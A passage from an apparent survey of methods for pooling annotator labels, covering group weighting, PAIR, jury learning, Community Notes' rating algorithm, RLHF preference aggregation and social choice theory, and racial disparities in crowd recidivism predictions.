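A project that knows which group each annotator belongs to can give more weight to votes from groups with too few members in the pool. This method, called group weighting, does not require predicting anyone's labels. It is similar to reliability weighting, which gives more weight to votes from annotators who seem accurate.

### Weighted voting

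Ueda and colleagues give annotator $i$'s vote on item $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{p(a_i)\,n_j}{n_j(a_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is the annotator's group, $p(a_i)$ is the share of influence the project wants that group to have, $n_j$ is the number of annotators who labelled the item, and $n_j(a_i)$ is how many of them belong to the group.

In the ten-annotator example, equal influence means $p$ is 0.5 for both groups. A vote from group A then counts as 0.5 × 10/7 = 0.71 and a vote from group B as 0.5 × 10/3 = 1.67. The four "toxic" votes add up to 5.71 out of 10, so the share for "toxic" rises from 40% to 57% and the hard label changes to "toxic".

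Ueda and colleagues prove that the weighted share is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. If members of group A call the comment toxic with probability $z_A$ and members of group B with probability $z_B$, the expected share is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.71\,z_A + 3 \times 1.67\,z_B}{10} = 0.5\,z_A + 0.5\,z_B.$$

With nine annotators from group A and one from group B, each group A annotator would get a weight of 0.56 and the group B annotator a weight of 5, and the expected share would be the same. The proof assumes that the group B annotators label like the rest of group B, which may be false if the project recruited them all from one website.

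The price is a less stable result. Each member of group B now has 17% of the total weight and each member of group A has 7%. Survey statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of annotators:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_i w_{ij}^2} = \frac{100}{11.9} \approx 8.4.$$

The weighted share is about as stable as an unweighted share from 8.4 people, a small loss of stability, but the new hard label is fragile. If one member of group B had clicked "not toxic" instead, the share would drop back to 40%. If the one person in group A who disagreed with the rest of the group had misclicked, the correct share would be exactly 50%, a tie.

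The loss is larger with fewer annotators. With four from group A and one from group B, the effective number is 3.2, and the group B annotator decides the label unless all four others disagree, which ties the vote. If a project draws five people per comment from a large pool that is 30% group B, about 17% of comments will have no annotator from group B, and therefore no group B vote to weight.

### Pooling each group separately

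Ueda and colleagues also tested a correction that pools each group's labels separately and then averages the results, weighting each group by its desired share of influence. With plain vote shares, this gives the same 57% as weighted voting. With Dawid–Skene, the result differs because the method then compares group B's members only with one another, not with a consensus that group A dominates.

Ordinary Dawid–Skene would still push each group's result to an extreme. If all ten annotators are 90% accurate, it gives nearly 0% toxic for group A and nearly 100% for group B, which average to 50%. Soft Dawid–Skene, the version that estimates shares of opinion, gives about 5% and 100%, which average to 53%.

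Ueda and colleagues also tried GroupAnno, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022 for annotators with few labels. It treats each annotator's confusion matrix as the average of a personal matrix and one shared by the group:

$$\tilde{\pi}^{(i)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\pi^{(i)} + P^{(a_i)}\right).$$

$P$ is meant to capture each group's general leaning so that it doesn't affect the estimated label. But this treats the leaning as a distortion of an opinion both groups share, which is a poor description when their values really conflict.

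In a simulation, 200 annotators from one group and 400 from another labelled every item, and each group leaned towards a different answer. Weighted voting had the lowest error with 100 items, and separate pooling with Soft Dawid–Skene had the lowest error with 150 or more. GroupAnno's estimates were unstable, so it did no better than leaving the groups uncorrected, even though the simulation followed GroupAnno's assumptions.

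Ueda and colleagues ran a test using real people's answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should save in an emergency. They used 18,528 choices between male and female characters, half made by men and half by women. Men's and women's choices did not differ noticeably, so the researchers exaggerated the difference by changing a growing share of answers to make people favour their own gender. They then halved the number of women and tried to recover the vote shares from the balanced data.

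Weighted voting had the lowest error at every level of exaggeration, followed by separate pooling with Soft Dawid–Skene. The 1,853 annotators had made only about ten choices each, too few for Soft Dawid–Skene to estimate good confusion matrices. Weighted voting also had an advantage because the target was a vote share. Ueda and colleagues recommend weighted voting for sparse data and separate pooling with Soft Dawid–Skene for dense data. Their advice seems reasonable, but the evidence comes from simulated or altered labels and a single attribute with two values.

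### Copying labels to match a population

The same idea works on training data. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Population-Aligned Instance Replication), Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) divide each group's share of the population by its share of the annotator pool, then copy the group's labels roughly in proportion to the result. If groups A and B each make up half the population, using three copies of every group A label and seven of every group B label reproduces the 57% exactly. Using one copy of each group A label and two of each group B label, rounded down from 2.33, gives 54%.

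Eckman and colleagues simulated annotators for 3,000 tweets, starting from real shares of people who had called each tweet offensive or hateful. Half the imaginary population was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than this to object, and the other half was more likely by the same amount. They trained classifiers on four versions of the labels:

| Training data | Labels per tweet from the less sensitive half | Labels per tweet from the more sensitive half |
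|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

For offensive language, unbalanced data made the predicted probabilities less accurate, and the error grew as the two halves moved further apart. PAIR kept the error close to its level with the representative data. The F1 score hardly differed among the four versions, since moving a prediction from 20% to 25% doesn't change a yes-or-no answer.

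PAIR did not help with hate speech, which was rarer. Models trained on unbalanced data sometimes had more accurate probabilities than the model trained on representative data. The design of the simulation may explain part of this odd result. If 5% of people originally called a tweet hateful and the two halves are shifted 20 points in opposite directions, the less sensitive half can only fall to 0%, while the other rises to 25%. A balanced mixture gives 12.5% and an unbalanced one about 8%, which is closer to the original 5% that Eckman and colleagues used for scoring. On tweets that 40–60% of people had called hateful, where this can't happen, PAIR and the representative data both seemed to do better than the unbalanced data.

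In this simulation, the researchers designed the two halves of the population to differ and knew who belonged to each. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used to set the weights are related to the labels. Copying labels also adds no information, because six labels from three people still reflect only three opinions.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning can include group B's view even when nobody from the group has labelled the comment. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, describe the following steps:

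1. The project chooses a jury, such as twelve people with equal numbers of men and women.
2. The system randomly picks annotators from the dataset who fit these seats.
3. A per-annotator model predicts how each of them would rate the comment.
4. The system averages the predicted ratings, or takes a majority vote if the labels are categories.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with 100 different juries and returns the median result.

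The median prevents a few unusual juries or bad predictions from deciding the outcome. The system also reports how often juries with the same composition disagreed, and it can search for the smallest change in composition that would reverse a decision. For example, if a large pool labeled the way the ten annotators did, a twelve-person jury with four members from group B would give "toxic" 43% of the votes on average. Replacing two members of group A with members of group B would raise that to 57%.

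Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 by five people. Their model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made one prediction per comment. A version given only the annotators' groups had an error of 0.81, so group membership alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. The error fell most for predictions of Black annotators' ratings, from 1.12 to 0.65. For juries of ten people who had all rated the same comment, the error in the average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

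The researchers then asked 18 online moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable designs, the proportion of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the proportion of non-White people among the original annotators. The juries reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual. But the juries also relied on a different prediction model from the classifier's, so some decisions would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the original annotators. The 13.6% figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of giving minorities more seats.

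The method can use different prediction models. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared the original model with a newer one, which predicted ratings at least as well on every dataset and trained about twice as fast. The newer model's advantage was clearest on safety data with little agreement between annotators.

### Predicting the view of the group a comment targets

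Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that the people a comment might harm are usually well placed to judge it, because they bear the harm and are more likely to know the context. Someone designing a jury may not recognise which group a comment is about, so the paper's system uses one model to predict which group or groups the comment targets and another to predict how annotators from those groups would rate it. If the example comment contained a slur against group B, the system would output group B's predicted rating, however few of its members were in the pool.

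On the data that Gordon and colleagues used, the error in predicting the target group's average rating was 0.59 points, 22% lower than the 0.76 points for a baseline model that used no information about the annotators. For comments that members of the target group found at least somewhat offensive, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.80.

Identifying the targeted group was harder. On 100 hand-checked comments, the system identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least one right group 81% of the time. The rating scores cover annotators from whichever group the system identified, so they don't appear to count a wrong target as an error. A moderation system that followed the predictions could therefore give weight to the predicted views of the wrong group. Fleisig and colleagues suggest the more cautious approach of sending a comment to a human moderator when the target group's predicted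 view differs from the majority's.

The results of Fleisig and colleagues also conflict with those of Gordon and colleagues on whether identifying individual annotators reduces error. Gordon and colleagues reduced their error from 0.81 to 0.61 by adding annotator IDs to group information. The model of Fleisig and colleagues had an error of 0.88 when given only the text. Adding IDs raised it to 0.92, while adding demographics instead lowered it to 0.79. The results probably differ because Fleisig and colleagues wrote the ID into the text as an arbitrary number, which a language model can't easily use, while Gordon and colleagues gave each annotator an embedding.

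### How well do demographics stand in for viewpoints?

All these methods require sorting labellers into groups, which projects usually do by demographics. But demographics are weak predictors of an individual's labels. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people labelling the same item in three datasets. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was 63–71%.

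In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues added layers for demographic groups to a model that predicts each annotator's toxicity labels, and found no significant improvement. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators.

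Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on five tasks with 2,614 annotators. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for annotators whose other labels were in the training data. But the gain was concentrated among annotators whom the model could identify by a combination of characteristics unique in the test data. Annotator IDs helped much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made almost no further difference. Demographics barely improved predictions for annotators who were not in the training data.

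This weakens the case for replacing missing members of a group with predictions. It also raises a doubt about the gains that Fleisig and colleagues reported. They tested on new comments but not on new annotators, and over 91% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers in their data belonged to only one person. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising individuals.

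The main reply is that weighting aims to correct a group's share of the vote, and individual quirks partly cancel out when many votes are combined. Wang and colleagues point out that if $n$ people's quirks are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, they add only $\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error of an average, while real differences between groups remain. The researchers gave language models each annotator's demographics and asked the models to reason about how these might affect the answer.

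| Models | Correct predictions for individuals | Squared error, group shares | Squared error, overall shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, text only | 58.7% | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Prompted, with demographics | 58.8% | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| Trained, text only | 58.3% | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Trained, with demographics | 56.5% | 0.181 | 0.075 |

Demographics didn't improve individual accuracy, averaged over the two labels, but did improve the predicted shares. Some of that improvement may come from more varied answers. A model given only the text has no information about the annotators, so its predicted share tends towards 0% or 100%. Varied answers produce a share in between, which is often closer to the truth even if they vary for the wrong reasons. Giving the models randomly shuffled demographics would test this.

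Differences in opinion between groups are also larger than the gaps in agreement. For two groups of equal size, the gap between same-group and cross-group agreement equals the square of the difference in how often they choose "offensive". A gap of 3.1 points therefore means a typical difference of about 18 points. Raising a group's influence from 30% to 50% moves the result by a fifth of that difference, or about 3.5 points, which is enough to reverse only close votes. The two groups in the ten-annotator example differ by 86 points, far more than real demographic groups usually do.

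Averages over a whole dataset can miss items where group differences are large. *Who and What?* found no clear effect of any annotator characteristic on its own across two full datasets, one of hate speech and one of offensive language. But in the offensive language data, hateful words affected the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. Weighting by age could therefore matter for comments with such words and have almost no effect on others. Sirotkina found, in about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 Americans, that the characteristic that divided people varied from image to image, so fixed weights for race or gender will often correct for the wrong division.

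Attitudes may be more useful than demographics. In experiments by Fleisig and colleagues, a model given only an annotator's race had an error of 0.88, the same as a model given no information about the annotator. Using only the annotator's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem reduced the error slightly, to 0.87. Combining race, that opinion and the types of social media the annotator used reduced it to 0.79, as much as the full set of demographics did.

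Even accurate weights depend on an annotator's group, regardless of their opinion. In the ten-annotator example, the member of group A who voted "toxic" agrees with group B, but equal weighting reduces that person's vote from 1 to 0.71. If someone in group B had considered the comment harmless, their vote would have risen to 1.67. Jury learning draws individual jurors partly to show such disagreements within groups, but the median verdict hides them unless someone looks at the spread across jurors.

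### Small groups and privacy

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that finer-grained characteristics explain people's perspectives better, and that most research looks at single factors or limited combinations. But more detailed groups quickly become too small to weight. The form that Gordon and colleagues gave moderators had seven options for race, four for gender and four for politics, or 112 combinations, while each comment had only five annotators. Some juries required more people with a particular combination than the whole dataset contained, so the researchers had to drop about 4% of the requested seats.

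A model can fill such gaps by using the labels of similar people, but an experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues suggests that it then learns little about the missing group. Recruiting more members of the group costs more but adds real opinions. Fleisig and colleagues warn that predictions are no substitute for adequate representation among annotators.

Detailed profiles create a privacy risk too. If only one annotator has a particular combination of characteristics, an outsider may be able to identify that person and see how they labelled every comment. This is especially serious for characteristics such as sexual orientation, which can expose people to discrimination. The three questions that Fleisig and colleagues found collect less information but still cover race. Some annotators also give false answers about themselves, and weighting would then increase the influence of people who aren't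 in the group.

### Who chooses the weights?

Giving every group equal influence and matching the population can both seem neutral, but they can produce opposite labels. In the ten-annotator example, the share for "toxic" depends on group B's influence as follows.

| Rule for the weights | Group B's influence | Share for "toxic" | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the annotators as recruited | 30% | 40% | Not toxic |
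| Give both groups equal influence | 50% | 57% | Toxic |
| Match a population that is 10% group B | 10% | 23% | Not toxic |
| Ask only the group the comment targets, if that is group B | 100% | 100% | Toxic |

PAIR would reduce group B's influence if its members made up a larger share of the project's recruits than of the population. This makes sense for estimating public opinion, but it leaves a small minority outvoted. Weighting groups equally protects the minority, but the result then depends on how the groups are defined. If the project split group B in two and gave all three groups equal influence, group B's members would together have 67% of the influence instead of 50%.

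Asking only the targeted group avoids setting a percentage, but someone still has to decide that this group's view should prevail. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is harder to apply when a comment sets two groups against each other.

Gordon and colleagues accept that whoever picks the jury could exclude a relevant group or choose racist jurors. They reply that an ordinary classifier also has an implicit jury, which was 74% White in their data, and that an explicit choice is easier to challenge. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people affected by the system try out alternatives. A project that uses weighted votes can similarly calculate each label under several sets of weights. If a comment's label changes with the weights, as it does in the table, the project can send the comment to a moderator and show how each group voted.

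## Which rules other than majority can produce a single decision?

Group weights change how much each vote counts, but the label with the larger total still wins. A project can also leave the votes unweighted and change the rule that turns them into a decision. The table applies four rules to the ten-annotator example.

| Rule | What it compares | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 6 votes against 4 | Not toxic |
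| Max-min: satisfy the worst-served group as far as possible | "Toxic" satisfies 14% of group A; "not toxic" satisfies 0% of group B | Toxic |
| Cross-group support: require a majority in each group | "Toxic" fails in group A; "not toxic" fails in group B | None |
| Lower threshold: flag the comment if at least 30% call it toxic | 40% did | Toxic |

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Every other rule in the table lacks at least one of these properties. Max-min and cross-group support depend on who cast each vote, and a lower threshold makes "toxic" easier to reach than "not toxic".

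### Max-min and cost-based thresholds

With two groups and two labels, max-min always picks the same label as giving the groups equal weight. If shares $a$ and $b$ of the two groups choose "toxic", max-min picks that label when

$$\min(a,b) > 1-\max(a,b),$$

which is the same as $a+b>1$, or an average share above one half. In the example, the average is 57%.

Equal weighting and max-min can give different labels when there are three groups. Suppose 10% of the first group, 20% of the second and 95% of the third choose "toxic". Equal weighting averages these to 42%, so the label is "not toxic". Max-min picks "toxic", because that label satisfies 10% of its worst-served group, while "not toxic" satisfies only 5% of its own. The middle group has no influence on the max-min result, and one nearly unanimous group overrides two others that mostly disagree with it.

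A threshold based on costs needs no information about groups. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment is toxic, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of leaving a toxic comment up and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of removing a harmless one. Removing the comment has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

At $p=0.4$, a moderator should remove the comment if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But 40% is the share of annotators who chose "toxic", not the probability that the comment is toxic. In the earlier calculation with annotators who are 90% accurate, that probability was 1.2%, so removal would make sense only if a miss were more than 81 times as bad. On a subjective task, $p$ can instead stand for the share of readers who would find the comment toxic, with the harm of each error counted per reader. Like a soft label, the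 formula then ignores whether the objections all come from one group.

Cross-group support leaves the example undecided, so the outcome depends on the platform's default. A platform that removes comments only when both groups object would leave this one up, as it would under majority voting, but a platform that hides comments until both groups approve them would keep it hidden. The rule therefore works best where doing nothing is acceptable or a person can decide the unresolved cases.

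### How Community Notes looks for agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses a form of cross-group support on a large scale. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In labelling terms, each note is an item and each rating is a label. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, built from X's open-source algorithm.

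The algorithm predicts the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous this rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The algorithm finds the scale that best explains who agreed with whom in past ratings, without any data about anyone's politics.

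Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, describe how the algorithm separates general helpfulness from appeal to one side. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, and the penalty on $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$ is five times as heavy as that on $f_u$ and $f_n$. When either helpfulness or a shared viewpoint could explain a note's support, the algorithm therefore tends to attribute it to the shared viewpoint.

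Suppose a large crowd has seven raters from group A for every three from group B. Group A is at −1 on the scale and group B at +1, and $\mu+i_u$ is 0.2 for everyone. Leaving out the penalties, two notes with the same overall approval get different scores:

| | Group A rating it helpful | Group B rating it helpful | All raters | $i_n$ | $f_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that only group A likes | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.30 | −0.50 |
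| Note that both groups like | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 |

According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Anything in between "needs more ratings". To appear publicly, a note must also have an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5 and pass further checks. The one-sided note fails, although 70% of raters found it helpful.

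The score also depends on how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty acts like about nine imaginary ratings of zero:

$$i_n = \bar r\,\frac{k}{k+8.97},$$

where $k$ is the number of ratings and $\bar r$ is the average amount left after subtracting the raters' generosity and viewpoint. The note that both groups like has an $\bar r$ of 0.50, so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This protects the system from publishing a note on the strength of a few lucky ratings, but it also holds back good notes that few people see.

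### What Community Notes leaves out

X displays few of the notes that users write. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), 88.5% of notes never got past "needs more ratings". Chuai and colleagues found that X displayed 10.0% of 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. Of the displayed notes, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes received a surge of new ratings after they were displayed, and people who usually agreed with the note's writer became more supportive while people who usually disagreed became more hostile. Agreement across viewpoints can therefore break down once a wider crowd sees the note.

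Some of these notes deserved to stay hidden, so a low publication rate alone doesn't show that the rule works badly. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites more direct evidence from a study of misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note. X never showed that note in 74% of cases. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that passed all the main tests except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have passed if further ratings had resembled the ones they already had. Many had little chance of getting those ratings, since 44% of the older notes in this third received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

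Notes that do appear tend to be late. Laprevotte cites an average delay of 26 hours and research finding that roughly 80% of a post's engagement happens before its note is visible. But in another study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

The rule also produces few decisions on divisive subjects. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, told the Oversight Board that about half of notes concerned "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. During the 2024 riots in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that spread false information made 1,060 posts, and only one received a note. That figure doesn't show how many of the posts were misleading or had a note waiting for approval. Still, a rule that requires agreement will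 usually produce no decision where people disagree, and a toxicity dataset labelled this way would be missing labels for the comments that divide groups A and B.

Another weakness is the single scale of viewpoints, which X keeps "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). The Oversight Board warns that a single scale may suit a country divided mainly by party better than one also divided by religion, language and caste. Two large groups that disagree about politics may share a prejudice against a minority, and the algorithm would then treat their agreement on a hostile note as a sign of quality. If members of the minority rarely take part, the ratings won't reveal the problem.

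In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they knew. With 20,000 notes and 10,750 honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in every condition. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. The two tests also differed in other settings, but the contrast suggests that sparse ratings cause much of the loss. In further simulations, dishonest raters, at 5–20% of the total, could suppress notes they targeted. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had not detected coordinated abuse of its own system.

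Laprevotte tested a rule that relies less on the number of ratings. The rule publishes a note if its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as for five notes that X published earlier, with each side counted separately. Further checks guard against weak or fragile support. In a replay of 857,256 recent notes, this rule would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X published. X shows some notes to randomly chosen raters, and 85.8% of their ratings of the added notes were "helpful", compared with 90.8% for the notes X published. When both rules published a note, the new rule did so a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. The new rule would make it harder for coordinated accounts to suppress a note but easier to promote one.

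### Pooling choices between chatbot answers

The choice of rule also matters when developers train language models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to the pooled choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that

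$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}},$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$. This is the Bradley–Terry model.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. Fitting one reward to their choices puts the direct answer ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. This small lead still reflects the split among annotators, but the next stage of training can erase it. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is its probability before this training and $\beta$ is how strongly the training favours reward. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the model gives the direct one 60% of the time at $\beta=1$,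 88% at $\beta=5$ and 98% at $\beta=10$. The minority's preferred answer almost disappears, even though the reward model matches the 60/40 split exactly.

With more than two answers, the result also depends on whether developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a direct answer first, an answer with a short caveat second and an answer with long caveats last. The other 40% rank the answer with the short caveat first, the one with long caveats second and the direct answer last.

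| Answer | Average share preferring it to each alternative | Pairwise majorities won |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60% | 2 |
| Short caveat | 70% | 1 |
| Long caveats | 20% | 0 |

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to all the choices ranks answers by the first column of figures, a method called the Borda rule. The short caveat wins, and it is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last. Many developers first reduce each pair to its majority choice. The ranking then follows the second column, a method called the Copeland rule, and the direct answer wins. Keeping the individual choices gives the minority some influence here that the majority step removes.

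However, the Borda result depends on which answers the developers included. Without the long caveats, the direct answer beats the short caveat 60 to 40, even though nobody's opinion of those two answers has changed. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores, which is a problem for language models because they can generate many versions of the same answer.

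The match with the Borda rule also requires complete data and a reward model that can score every answer independently. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, and a model that cannot score every answer independently can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

### Max-min and separate rewards

Max-min training fits a reward model to each group's choices and then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the method came close to serving both groups equally only when the minority's share was roughly 20% or more. As the share fell below that, the answers suited the minority less. A likely reason is that a small group supplies too few choices to train a good reward model. Max-min training also assumes that the same score means the same level of satisfaction in both groups.

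A project can instead keep several reward models without merging them. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* with 60 simulated annotators who made 971 choices. A third of the annotators preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. The researchers sorted the annotators into three clusters and fitted a reward model to each.

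| Accuracy in predicting choices | One pooled reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Best-served group | 56.2% | 73.1% |
| Worst-served group | 40.3% | 63.5% |

The gap between groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. But guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so the pooled model had learned nothing useful. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about pooled rewards that work. Gopinadh and colleagues also call one group the majority and the others minorities, although each group had 20 annotators. They did not train a language model with the rewards.

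In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 20 people in Malaysia. Three of them judged each of 107 prompts. Each prompt came with three answers, and judges could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

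The 79% figure doesn't show that different cultural and historical viewpoints can each be valid, although Chua and colleagues interpret it as evidence that they can. Participants accepted 65% of the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that results depend heavily on what annotators are asked. Annotators who must choose one answer can't report that both are fine, and the reward model then learns a preference that they may not have.

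A language model can also give different people different answers, which a moderator deciding whether to remove a comment cannot do. Halpern and colleagues describe sets of reward models that together reproduce the annotators' split. In the 60/40 example, a reward model that favours directness could be used for 60% of answers and one that favours caveats for the other 40%. The system could also show both answers or let the user choose. Gârbacea goes further and argues for learning each user's preferences, within safety limits that apply to everyone. This would serve the 40% well on matters of style, but Gârbacea accepts that it could trap people in filter bubbles.

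Random selection doesn't always help a minority. A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it, on average, in a majority vote. If majorities prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each of the three has a chance of being picked. But if one answer beats every other, even by 51 to 49, the lottery always picks it.

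### What social choice theory can settle

Gârbacea appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a founding result of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking can always meet three conditions. The result must respect unanimous preferences, the order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may dictate the outcome. The Borda rule breaks the second condition in the example above, where adding the long caveats changed the order of the other two answers.

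Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between "toxic" and "not toxic", because majority voting meets all its conditions when there are only two options. The theorem also doesn't transfer directly to RLHF. As Gârbacea acknowledges, it is about rankings of separate options, while RLHF fits numerical rewards to probabilities of choice. A project could satisfy all of Arrow's conditions by adding up how strongly each person prefers each answer, if it could measure that strength on a scale that means the same for everyone.

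Ordinary preference labels don't record how strongly annotators prefer an answer. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer the direct answer and 40% strongly prefer the caveats. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, the labels are the same as they would be if the 60% had the strong preference. Halpern and colleagues also report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong, opposing views. Two comparisons per annotator can be enough under certain assumptions, if the project records which choices came from the same person.

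A project can therefore use social choice theory to learn which properties its rule has and what information it would need to do better. The theory can't settle whether treating annotators equally matters more than protecting the worst-served group. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that people who never label anything also have a stake in the labels. They suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could decide how much weight each group of stakeholders gets. The developer would then no longer make that decision, but the council would need its own voting rule.

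## Does pooling make labels fairer to the people they describe?

The rules compared so far divide influence among annotators. Fairness to the people described is a separate question that matters most when each item describes a person. In a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, 400 online annotators predicted whether criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Each annotator read short descriptions of 50 defendants, and 20 annotators judged each of the 1,000 defendants. Researchers call this dataset Crowd Judgment.

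Pooling improved accuracy only slightly. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019) reanalysed the data and found that individual annotators were right 62% of the time on average, and the majority 67.0%. If every annotator had been 62% accurate on every defendant and had erred independently, a majority vote of 20 annotators would have been right about 86% of the time. The annotators must therefore have shared many of their mistakes.

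The rates of those mistakes also differed by race. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the crowd wrongly predicted reoffending for 37.1% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 27.2% of the white ones. Among defendants who did reoffend, it wrongly predicted that 29.2% of Black defendants and 40.3% of white defendants would not. Hiding each defendant's race made little difference, probably because details such as past convictions are correlated with race.

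The demographic parity gap here is the difference between two groups of defendants in the share labelled "will reoffend", whether or not the labels are right. *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh, 2023) reports a gap of 16.6 percentage points in the majority labels. *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints* (Goel and Faltings, 2019) shows that recorded reoffending rates also differ, at 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants in the larger database from which the 1,000 came. The crowd seems to have exaggerated this recorded difference of about 12 points, although the two figures cover different sets of defendants.

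### How a 10-point gap becomes 18

Majority voting can widen the gap between how often two groups receive a "yes" label, even if it treats every vote identically. Suppose each annotator independently says "yes" to 60% of the items about one group and 50% of those about another. A majority of five annotators says "yes" to 68.3% of the first group's items and 50% of the second's, so the gap grows from 10 points to about 18. With 25 annotators, it grows to about 35 points.

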